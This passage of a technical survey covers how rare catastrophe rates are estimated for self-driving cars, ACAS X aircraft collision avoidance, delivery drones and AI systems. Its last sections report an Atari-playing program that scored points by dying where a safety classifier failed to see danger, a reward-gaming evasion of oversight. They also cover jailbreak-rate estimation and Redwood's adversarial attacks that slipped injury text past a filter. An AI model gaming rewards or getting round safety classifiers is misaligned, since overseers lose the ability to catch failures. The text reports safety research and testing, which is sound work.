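The simulated results are more convincing. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million trips in normal traffic and found a true simulated rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million trips. The altered traffic gave matching estimates, both overall and for each crash type, with about a hundredth as many trips. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic, but the speed-up was only about 2,000 because the weights varied. The speed-up also excludes training, which used 500 processor cores, but the trained traffic worked about as well on a second driving model without retraining.

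The speed-ups of more than 100,000 come from track tests in which a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Even the accelerated method would have needed thousands of laps with detailed driver models, which was too many for a university team, so the team used simplified models that needed only a few laps. The tests thus estimated the car's crash rate among simplified drivers, which is less useful than its rate among realistic ones.

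### Autoware's crash rate

For the 2026 assessment, the Michigan group tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Liu and colleagues put Autoware's crash rate at 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, had already reported the same figure.

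A car that crashes once every 330 miles hardly needs importance sampling, because thirty crashes would take about 10,000 miles of normal simulated traffic, compared with ten million for a car as safe as a human driver. The simulator's accuracy also matters less, since it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion. The Autoware test shows that the whole procedure can be run on real software, but the 2023 comparison is still the better evidence that the amplification works at low crash rates.

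The simulation also exposed faults in Autoware. When another vehicle edged into its path at the entrance to a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new route and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of test scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the Michigan team reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to let a crossing car pass, because it didn't account for the other car's red light when predicting its movement. A simulation can find such faults as long as its situations could really happen, but estimating a rate also requires knowing how often they do.

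The group separately tested 14 basic skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, in situations of varying difficulty. Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases. The testers picked harder situations more often, so that percentage is not a crash rate, but it is alarming because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it.

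Supplying exact positions skips the *perception* software, which turns sensor data into a list of objects. Feng and colleagues also skipped it in their track tests. A simulator that skips perception cannot reproduce the Cruise crash, in which the software wrongly located the woman at the side of the car. The assessment also covered only daytime driving in good weather at up to 30 mph, and it counted crashes of every severity, not only catastrophes.

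In principle, a tester could use the same method to estimate the risk of a single action. The simulator would start from a chosen situation, make the car take a chosen action, and then run the car's usual policy many times in altered traffic. But the Autoware laps took 936 hours on several large cloud servers, or about 16 minutes each. A car that must decide in a tenth of a second can't wait for thousands of simulated trips. It would need a faster model trained in advance on such results, and that model would add its own errors.

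### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling requires a good idea of which events to amplify. *Subset simulation*, which engineers have used for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail, finds its way to the failure in stages. It splits one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

$$\Pr(F) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_L \mid F_{L-1}),$$

where each event $F_l$ is closer to failure than the one before, and $F_L$ is the failure $F$. In traffic, a tester could score each trip by how close the car came to another vehicle. The tester simulates 20,000 trips, keeps the closest tenth, and makes small random changes to those until there are 20,000 again, discarding any change that takes the car further away than the cut-off. The closest tenth of the new set is then among the closest 1% of all trips. Five stages reach an event with a probability of one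 in 100,000.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million plain samples, but only about 100,000 with subset simulation. Like the extreme value method, subset simulation uses near misses, but it keeps simulating until it reaches actual crashes, so it does not have to assume a shape for the tail.

The method depends on the score used to decide which simulated trips to keep. If the score measures closeness to other vehicles, the early stages will probably discard trips on which the car is about to hit a person it failed to detect. Designing a score requires knowing in advance how failures develop, and for a language model there is no obvious equivalent of distance.

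Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-made score with one based on a neural network's internal representation of each input. They used examples of normal and failed inputs to locate the failures in that representation, then scored each new input by how close it was to those failures. They first tested the method on a program that recognises handwritten digits, where they could find the true error rate by brute force. The method's estimates were off by 400 to 500 times less, on average, than those of ordinary subset simulation with carefully tuned settings. Ordinary subset simulation consistently overestimated the error rate.

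Researchers can also check estimates for language models by brute force if the target is simple enough. In 2024, Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated the probability that a model produces one particular token, which is a word or part of a word. With enough random prompts, researchers can count how often the token actually appears. Wang and colleagues describe the method as using importance sampling for a fixed model and a fixed distribution of prompts, with the sampling retuned for each new behaviour. A token is also much easier to recognise than a harmful answer, which can take many forms.

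Wang and colleagues estimated how often *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, would succeed in a population of mostly harmless users. This is closer to what developers worry about. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values came from a limited sample and were uncertain by about ±28%, so the test cannot show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

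The jailbreak estimates also needed a correction from labelled data, meaning examples already marked as successful jailbreaks or not. The method estimates how often a prompt falls into a suspicious region, and then multiplies by

$$\frac{\text{share of suspicious prompts that are jailbreaks}}{\text{share of jailbreaks that are suspicious}}.$$

Suppose that half of the prompts in the suspicious region are jailbreaks and that the region contains 80% of all jailbreaks. The correction is then 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If attackers invent a technique that leaves only 8% of jailbreaks in the region, the correction should be ten times as large, but the developer won't know that without new labelled examples. After Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack and refitted the correction, the average error was 2.9%. The calculation also requires the share of users who are attackers, which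 no simulation can measure.

They also prove a bound on how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, even if the tester stops early. At 95% confidence, the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability. A developer who wants to keep a risk below a limit needs protection against estimates that are too low, which this bound does not provide.

### Mobileye's argument about simulators

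All these brute-force checks compare a fast estimate with a slow one from the same source, so they show that the fast method works but not that simulated drivers behave like real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that even a successful comparison with real roads would not show that the simulated drivers will behave realistically around the next version of the software.

In their example, mentioned earlier, a new policy makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones, causing an accident every 100 million hours that the simulator never shows. This is consistent with the successful comparison, because the old policy never made the manoeuvre. Catching the problem in real traffic would take about 300 million hours of driving with the new policy, which the simulator was built to avoid.

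The argument proves that a guarantee for one policy does not automatically carry over to another. It doesn't establish how often simulators fail in this way, and if an update barely changes how the car drives, most of the old evidence probably still applies. But the step from the Michigan calibration to a self-driving car is large, because the simulator is matched to records of crashes between human drivers, and the testers then add a machine driver to that traffic.

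A simulator that reproduces the human crash rate could still mispredict a self-driving car's crash rate if it models inattention wrongly. As an invented example, suppose drivers in one simulator often overlook a neighbouring vehicle for one second, while drivers in another rarely do so but for three seconds at a time. Engineers could tune both to produce three crashes per million miles among human drivers. A self-driving car with quick reactions might avoid 90% of the crashes from short lapses but only 30% of those from long ones. The first simulator would then predict 0.3 crashes per million miles for the car and the second 2.1, seven times as many. Engineers could not tell from crash totals alone which simulator was more realistic, because both match the human total.

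Human drivers may also react differently to a self-driving car. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind far less often than human drivers did, but the reduction in being hit from behind was much smaller. Recordings of human drivers following each other can't show whether this is because drivers misjudge when a robotaxi will brake.

Liu and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They attribute the gap mainly to the quality of simulated sensor data and the realism of simulated people, and they consider simulating human driving accurately over long periods an unsolved problem.

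### Adding the simulation gap to the estimate

One response is to run the same situations in the simulator and with a real car, and compare the results. The Michigan team drove a real car running Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles, with its perception system still bypassed, and saw a variety of crashes like those in the simulation. They also put a Tesla through ten situations with a dummy car or a dummy child, and it passed them all. These demonstrations were too small to measure the gap between simulated and real results.

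A larger test programme could measure part of the simulator's error if the testers chose the right runs. If they compare 1,000 ordinary trips with simulations of the same trips, and the real car never crashes where the simulated one didn't, then by the rule of three such mismatches could still affect up to 0.3% of trips. That is 3,000 times the crash rate in the cut-in example. If they compare 1,000 cut-ins instead and find no mismatch, the 0.3% applies only to cut-ins, which happen on one trip in 10,000, so the simulator could miss up to 0.3 crashes per million trips. This assumes that the staged cut-ins are typical of real ones and that only cut-ins cause crashes. If the other vehicles are virtual, the comparison tests only the simulated car, not the simulated drivers.

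He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose including the whole gap in a proof. They want developers to prove that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold and then keep lowering the threshold, rather than try to prove that a system can never fail. They call this *provable probabilistic safety*. Developers would first use formal methods to prove that some situations are completely safe. For the rest, the risk is below a threshold $\theta$ if

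$$\hat R + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the failure rate in simulation, and $E_{\text{sampling}}$ allows for the limited number of runs. The other two terms are the errors from simulating the system and its surroundings imperfectly. The inequality is correct, and it answers Mobileye's objection in principle, because a new policy would need new values for these terms. But using it requires an estimate of each term. He and colleagues describe both simulation error terms as difficult to calculate, and their paper presents a research plan rather than a demonstration.

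One suggested way to account for differences between simulated and real surroundings is to estimate how many times more often each situation occurs in reality than in the simulator. If no dangerous situation is more than three times as frequent in reality, and the car itself behaves the same in both, the real risk is at most three times the simulated risk. This method works for situations the simulator includes, such as another car cutting in, but not for a kind of crash it leaves out, because the ratio is then infinite.

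The cut-in example shows how the terms add up. The tester has seen ten crashes in 1,000 simulated cut-ins, has matched 1,000 cut-ins on a track without a mismatch, and is sure that real cut-ins are at most three times as frequent as simulated ones:

| Term | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| Simulated rate | 1.0 |
| Sampling error (ten crashes could mean a rate of up to 1.7) | 0.7 |
| Difference between the real and simulated car | 0.3 |
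| Difference between real and simulated traffic | 4.0 |
| Upper bound | 6.0 |

The second and third terms each hold with 95% confidence, so by the union bound the total holds with at least 90% confidence. This total is six times the simulated rate, and two thirds of it comes from not knowing how often people cut in on real roads. Running more simulations can reduce only the sampling error and the part of the traffic term that depends on that error. Recording more real traffic would lower the total more, since cut-ins are common enough to count. None of the terms covers the red-light crashes that the simulator left out.

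## Collision avoidance for aircraft and drones

A system with no time to calculate the risk of each action can rely on calculations made in advance. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing in 2009, does this with a table stored in its computer. For each of millions of situations, the table lists a penalty for every instruction the system could give the pilot, and for giving none.

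Mid-air collisions are too rare for counting them to be a practical way to test a collision avoidance system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate for passenger and cargo jets of about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, or $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ an hour, which is close to Mobileye's target for deaths in self-driving cars. Those jets fly about 75 million hours a year. If all of them switched to a new system, regulators would need 26 years without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than before.

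### Filling in the table

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. It assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line, and if they would pass too close, it tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest revision took nearly six years even though it changed little.

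The rules can also fail when somebody behaves unexpectedly. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not climbing and telling the second crew to climb instead.

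The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, penalties and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the version for airliners, a state consists of five quantities: the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the last advice given, and the time until they are too close horizontally. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists the actions as 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", which means no advice. The model assumes that the other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random and that the pilot responds to advice after a random delay.

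The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Issuing an advisory carries a small penalty, and strengthening or reversing one carries an extra penalty.

A method called dynamic programming then fills in the table, starting from the end of the encounter. At that point the aircraft have either had an NMAC or they haven't, so the cost is known. The program moves back one second and calculates the cost of each possible advisory from the costs it has just worked out. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of giving advice $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the cheapest advice from then on. If $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of being in state $s'$ a second later, then

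$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

If an NMAC carried a penalty of 1 and were the only penalty, $Q$ would be a per-action risk for NMACs. Per-action risk depends on what the system does afterwards. Working backwards solves this problem because, when the program computes $Q$ for a given second, it has already chosen the advice for every later second.

Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated that the model might need as many as 10 million states. Their program took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. In flight, the system takes new measurements every second. Because the measurements are imprecise, it keeps a list of states the aircraft might be in, averages the stored penalties for those states, weighted by probability, and picks the advice with the lowest average penalty. The stored penalties were calculated as if the system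 would know the exact state from the next second onwards, so they are too low if the measurements stay imprecise.

### The cost of not alerting

"No alert" has its own cost in every state, because the aircraft may still have an NMAC and the system may still have to alert later. As an invented example, suppose an NMAC costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1:

| Situation | Choice | Chance of an NMAC | NMAC cost | Alert cost | Total |
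|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds away | No alert yet | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| | Alert | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 25 seconds away, still converging | No alert yet | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| | Alert | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 second away, too late to avoid | No alert | certain | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| | Alert | certain | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 |

At 35 seconds the system waits because the other aircraft will probably pose no threat, even though waiting is two and a half times as risky as alerting. It also gives no alert in the last situation, because an alert would add a penalty without preventing anything. A simplified version of the logic that Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted likewise gives no alert in the last five seconds. So when ACAS X is silent, it may be because there is no threat or because a collision is unavoidable.

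ACAS X can handle the second case because it compares actions, whereas a fixed limit on risk would forbid them all.

However, the comparison depends on the penalties assigned to NMACs and alerts. If an NMAC is penalized 10,000 times as heavily as an alert, the system allows one extra NMAC to avoid 10,000 alerts, and somebody has to decide whether that tradeoff is right. Pilots who get too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting the system. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts happen during normal operations. They spent fifteen months adjusting the penalties and produced nine versions. The first three alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, which disrupts traffic. To correct this, the team raised the general penalty for alerts and penalized advice more heavily when it differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing.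 The final version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

The designers thus chose the penalties based on how the system behaved, and nobody can get the probability of an NMAC from the table. They needed a separate test to estimate it.

### Millions of simulated encounters

The test uses an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built one from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates starting positions and speeds, keeping real patterns such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The other part generates what each aircraft does from one second to the next. The testers simulate each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system and calculate the *risk ratio*:

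$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{NMAC with the system})}{\Pr(\text{NMAC without it})}.$$

Over millions of encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. They also separated the NMACs that the system failed to prevent from those it caused:

| For every 10,000 NMACs without a system | With ACAS X |
|---|---|
| Not prevented | 67 |
| Caused by the system's own advice | 81 |
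| Total | 148 |

More than half of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that remain with ACAS X in use would not have happened without it. The system is still well worth using, but a component added purely for safety has a catastrophe rate of its own, which can't be seen from the total alone.

The size of the benefit varies with the encounters simulated. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) compares a later version of ACAS X with TCAS on three sets of simulated encounters. ACAS X had 17% fewer NMACs in a set of about 75 million encounters, 20% fewer in a set of about 6 million, and 54% fewer in a set of 100,000. If each simulated encounter counts equally, even the smallest set contains nearly 2,000 NMACs, so chance can't explain the spread. The version of ACAS X was the same each time, so the uncertainty comes from the testers' choice of which encounters to treat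 as realistic.

The risk ratio also depends on whether the other aircraft has a system. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carried it and followed its advice, but by a factor of 8 when only one did.

To get a catastrophe rate from a risk ratio, an analyst has to multiply it by the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) without the system and by the chance that an NMAC becomes a collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate of less than 10% for that chance. Both the risk ratio and the rate of NMACs without the system can vary enormously between kinds of flying.

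Analysts sometimes apply a risk ratio from one kind of aircraft to another. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a simulation of air taxis over a city, accounts for ACAS X with a fixed risk ratio of 0.005 instead of modeling the system. That is a third of the ratio Holland and colleagues found for airliners. If the true ratio for air taxis were 0.05, the study's estimated collision rate would be ten times too low.

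Developers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft to check their simulator and find faults, keeping the aircraft safely apart throughout. That is far too few flights to measure a near mid-air collision (NMAC) probability of around 2 in 10,000.

### Searching for the most likely failures

Lee and colleagues looked for the remaining NMACs directly, using a method called *adaptive stress testing*. A search program controls the random events in a simulated encounter, such as when a pilot turns. It gains points for causing an NMAC and loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stay and the less likely the events are, so it learns to find the most likely way for the system to fail.

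A search of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, both carrying a prototype of ACAS X, found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. With three aircraft, the search found NMACs in 25 of 100 encounters. These are not failure rates, because the starting positions were dangerous and the program selected unfavorable random events. A search that finds no NMAC doesn't prove that the encounter is safe.

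In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb was by then climbing towards the other aircraft. In others, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the advice before complying. The most worrying failure involved three aircraft. Each pair coordinates so that one climbs and the other descends, but with three aircraft these arrangements can conflict. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally holds level while the others go around it. Here all three received them, so none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

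The team also searched 2,700 encounters for cases where one system failed and the other didn't. ACAS X had an NMAC that TCAS avoided in 10 encounters, and TCAS had one that ACAS X avoided in 22. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. A higher penalty for NMACs would presumably make it alert earlier, but pilots in other encounters would get more alerts.

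These searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obey after a fixed delay. An optimised table can perform poorly when assumptions like these are wrong. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that a system designed for pilots who all respond in the same way can be less safe when real pilots respond differently. They model a range of responses instead. A test won't reveal a wrong assumption about pilots if the table and the simulator share it.

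### Why this is easier in the air than on roads

The table is feasible because a few quantities are enough to describe an encounter in the air. Five quantities with 25 possible values each give about 10 million combinations. A table for a car at a junction with ten other road users would need the position and velocity of each, which is 40 quantities, or about $10^{56}$ combinations at 25 values each. Engineers can simplify the description, but not enough to make the table feasible without leaving out things that matter.

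Aircraft also have more time and space than cars. ACAS X usually gives advice 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, and the pilot can normally go up or down. Airliners carry transponders, radios that reply with their identity and altitude, so the system doesn't have to recognise them from a picture. A table built for airliners avoids most of the perception problem that caused Cruise's software to get an injured woman's position wrong. When two aircraft both have the system, it can coordinate opposite manoeuvres, which isn't possible between a car and a pedestrian. The software also changes far less often than Waymo's. RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018, nine years after work began, and manufacturers load the same table.

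Finally, ACAS X is the last of several protections. Airspace rules and air traffic controllers keep most aircraft apart without it, so errors in the table matter only in a small share of flights. Collisions are much more common where those protections are weaker. Small private aircraft in the United States often rely on pilots seeing each other, and most have no collision-avoidance system. They collide about once in 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jets.

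The advantage can also disappear near an airport. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters. The FAA is developing another version of ACAS X for them.

### Small drones

Many drones can't climb as fast as an airliner, so ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, uses gentler climbs and descents and adds instructions to turn. The table for turns has seven quantities instead of five, which would give about 6 billion combinations at 25 values each. Designers therefore use coarser steps and compress the table, sometimes with a neural network that approximates it. A small approximation error can then change which action gets the best score.

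A bigger problem for small drones is that the radar data come from other kinds of flying. Much of the data behind the airliner models comes from aircraft that carry transponders and are under air traffic control. A small drone flies low, perhaps along a power line, and may meet a glider or an ultralight with no transponder, which it has to detect with radar or a camera. Researchers have built encounter models for small drones partly from maps of infrastructure, and Katz and colleagues say that designers must rely on expert knowledge where a new type of aircraft has too little data. Relying on experts is reasonable for finding design faults, but a risk ratio from such a model is only as accurate as their guesses about traffic.

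The cost table doesn't cover trees or buildings. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated delivery drone that learns by trial and error to fly through a forest. A trained neural network controls the drone, so there is no table of costs to inspect. They divide the flight into phases and look for failures by adding sensor noise, slow motors, obstructed vision and wind of up to 40 mph. They state that the method can't give a formal guarantee for such a network.

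Drones can also kill people without meeting another aircraft. The two Amazon drones that cut their own power in 2024 had no conflict with other traffic. If a drone loses control over a populated area, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is roughly

$$\text{losses of control per hour} \times \text{people per square metre} \times \text{area in which the drone kills}.$$

A drone that kills everyone in a 10-square-metre area when it crashes would kill an average of 0.01 people per crash over a suburb with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre.

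A drone that loses its radio link usually follows stored instructions to fly home, circle or land. Suppose that flying home takes six minutes, the drone loses control once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of the resulting crashes kills somebody. Flying home then causes one death per 10 million flights. Landing immediately on an unseen spot might have a 1% chance of hitting somebody and, because the drone descends slowly, kill one in 100 of the people it hits. That is one death per 10,000 landings, so flying home is a thousand times safer. If the drone has also lost its position, flying home might end in a crash one time in ten. It would then cause one death per 1,000 flights, and landing would be safer. These numbers are invented, but the reversal shows why the drone must detect which fault it has.

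European regulators assess riskier drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which a group of national aviation authorities developed. Its target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In the suburban example, that target allows one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours.

But SORA doesn't usually require operators to measure that rate. An operator looks up a ground-risk class from the drone's size and speed and the density of people below, and can lower it with measures such as a parachute. A second class covers the chance of meeting other aircraft and depends mainly on the type of airspace. The two classes together determine one of six levels, each with requirements for design, maintenance, training and procedures. At the lower levels, the operator's own declaration is enough to show that many of these requirements are met.

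Categories make the method practical for a company with no flight record, but they are coarse. Areas with 600 and 4,500 people per square kilometre fall in the same density band, so the expected deaths per crash can differ more than sevenfold within it. The link between the requirements and the target is also partly a judgement. If operators who meet a level's requirements lose control ten times as often as the method assumes, they miss the target by a factor of ten, and nobody could tell from their paperwork.

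Analysts could check this against flight records. Showing from deaths alone that drones meet the target takes 3 million flight hours without a death. For a delivery company whose drones fly at 60 mph, that is 180 million miles, so even tens of millions of miles without a death would not be enough. Showing that drones lose control no more than once per 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours without a loss of control. This second method needs a hundredth of the flight hours because analysts can estimate the chance that a crash kills someone from measured areas and crowds, without extrapolating a curve as in the traffic studies. It assumes that crashes are independent of one another and of where people are. The first assumption can fail badly, since Amazon's two crashes followed the same software update.

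### The American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, drone companies have needed case-by-case exemptions to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. An executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final version, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed it. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December. The review was still under way as that deadline approached. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quoted a transport department official as saying the final text would closely resemble the public proposal.

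The FAA's proposed drone rule would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, according to *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Crewed aircraft would keep priority in busy controlled airspace, when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the original comments on the proposal concerned this change, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

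The change would also affect any estimate of collision risk. A drone can avoid an aircraft without spotting it if the aircraft broadcasts its position. If the aircraft doesn't broadcast, safety depends partly on its pilot seeing the small drone and giving way. The risk would therefore depend on how many glider and ultralight pilots buy a device to broadcast their position, which can't be predicted from the existing radar tracks.

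## Learning from human labels which actions are catastrophic

The designers of ACAS X could define the event they wanted to prevent by the distance between two aircraft. Many catastrophes have no such definition, but people can usually recognise them. Developers can instead have people label examples and train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to make the same judgements.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a formal model of this idea. An AI system acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the system observed and did. A judge can look at any transcript, even an invented one, and tell whether it is catastrophic. The system can therefore learn from catastrophes that have never happened, and training can begin before it has done anything in the world. The system has no time to consult the judge while it is acting.

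If humans could judge any number of transcripts, a simple training method would be to search every possible environment for one in which the system causes a catastrophe, penalise the system for that transcript, and repeat until the search found nothing. There are far too many environments to search, so Christiano suggested instead using an adversary that tries to construct situations in which the system fails. Training on the failures an adversary finds is called *adversarial training*.

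The model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens, which is false in Mobileye's example of a car surrounded by other cars on a highway. It also assumes that the judge is always right. Christiano expected a human judge to be good enough only for weak AI systems, since a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless. For powerful systems, he thought the judge would have to be a team of people and AI more competent than the system being trained.

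### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a simple version with a human judge in *Trial without Error* (2017). A program learned to play Atari games by trial and error while a person watched every frame. When the program was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over blocking such actions for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

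Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome in each game:

| Game | "Catastrophe" | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

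Without any oversight, the program caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them reduced the number but never eliminated them. In Pong, the program repeatedly lost what it had learned about avoiding the forbidden zone. Even after it had learned to play well, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

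Training went wrong in Road Runner because the program could score more points by dying at the right moment. It then repeated part of the first level, which earns more points than the harder second level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the classifier's training examples, so the classifier probably failed to recognise the danger. By exploring at random and repeating whatever scored well, the program was in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes, though it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

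Some of those mistakes came from the labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 labelled frames, then retrained the classifier. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which still means 1,000 deaths in ten million frames.

They also estimated the labour that harder tasks would need:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. For Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Catastrophic attempts were common because the program was a beginner. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from a program that good would take 110 days of continuous watching, or most of a year at eight hours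 a day. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

Collecting examples of catastrophic actions would take much longer with cars. If a car attempted a fatal action as rarely as human drivers have a fatal crash, somebody would have to watch it for 120 million hours to see 120 attempts. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggested using programs that look for catastrophes, so that catastrophes make up a larger share of the observations. This is practical in a game or a simulator, but not on a public road.

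The experiment was also easier than driving because the researchers slowed the games down for the human overseer and chose only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent. The overseer needed to see that the paddle was about to enter the zone but did not need to notice a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a task that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. A classifier rejected sentences that it scored as too likely to contain an injury.

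They trained each version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets. For the later versions, they replaced some of the ordinary snippets with examples designed to fool the classifier. Contractors wrote the first of these examples by hand, and another language model paraphrased them. Contractors then rewrote more snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

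The classifier was deliberately strict. The final version rejected any snippet that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the model could write another sentence instead. Rejecting a quarter of a self-driving car's harmless actions would affect its driving more.

On a fresh test set of 100,033 snippets, people found 2,447 injuries, and the final classifier missed two. The team estimated that $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ of the sentences that passed the filter would contain an injury, or about one in 45,000, with a 95% interval from zero to $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The version without adversarial training also missed two, and its estimated failure rate was $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$, but the test was far too small to distinguish the two classifiers.

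Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose:

| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rewriting tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Doubling the time is a modest gain for a system that is supposed never to fail. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that strict thresholds could make a filter very reliable on this task with little downside, and that adversarial training had helped against attacks like those it used, but that neither had eliminated failures. They also noted that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such low rates. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one accepted sentence in a million contains an injury requires checking three million accepted sentences and finding no injuries, which takes six million labels at two per sentence, as in their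 test.

The team later said that it had announced its results too positively and had fallen well short of its goal, a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Using the tool, one researcher took only about 40 minutes to get a passage past the classifier in which a character's eyes explode and the character dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Many of the contractors' examples were borderline, so the classifier had been trained on few failures this blatant.

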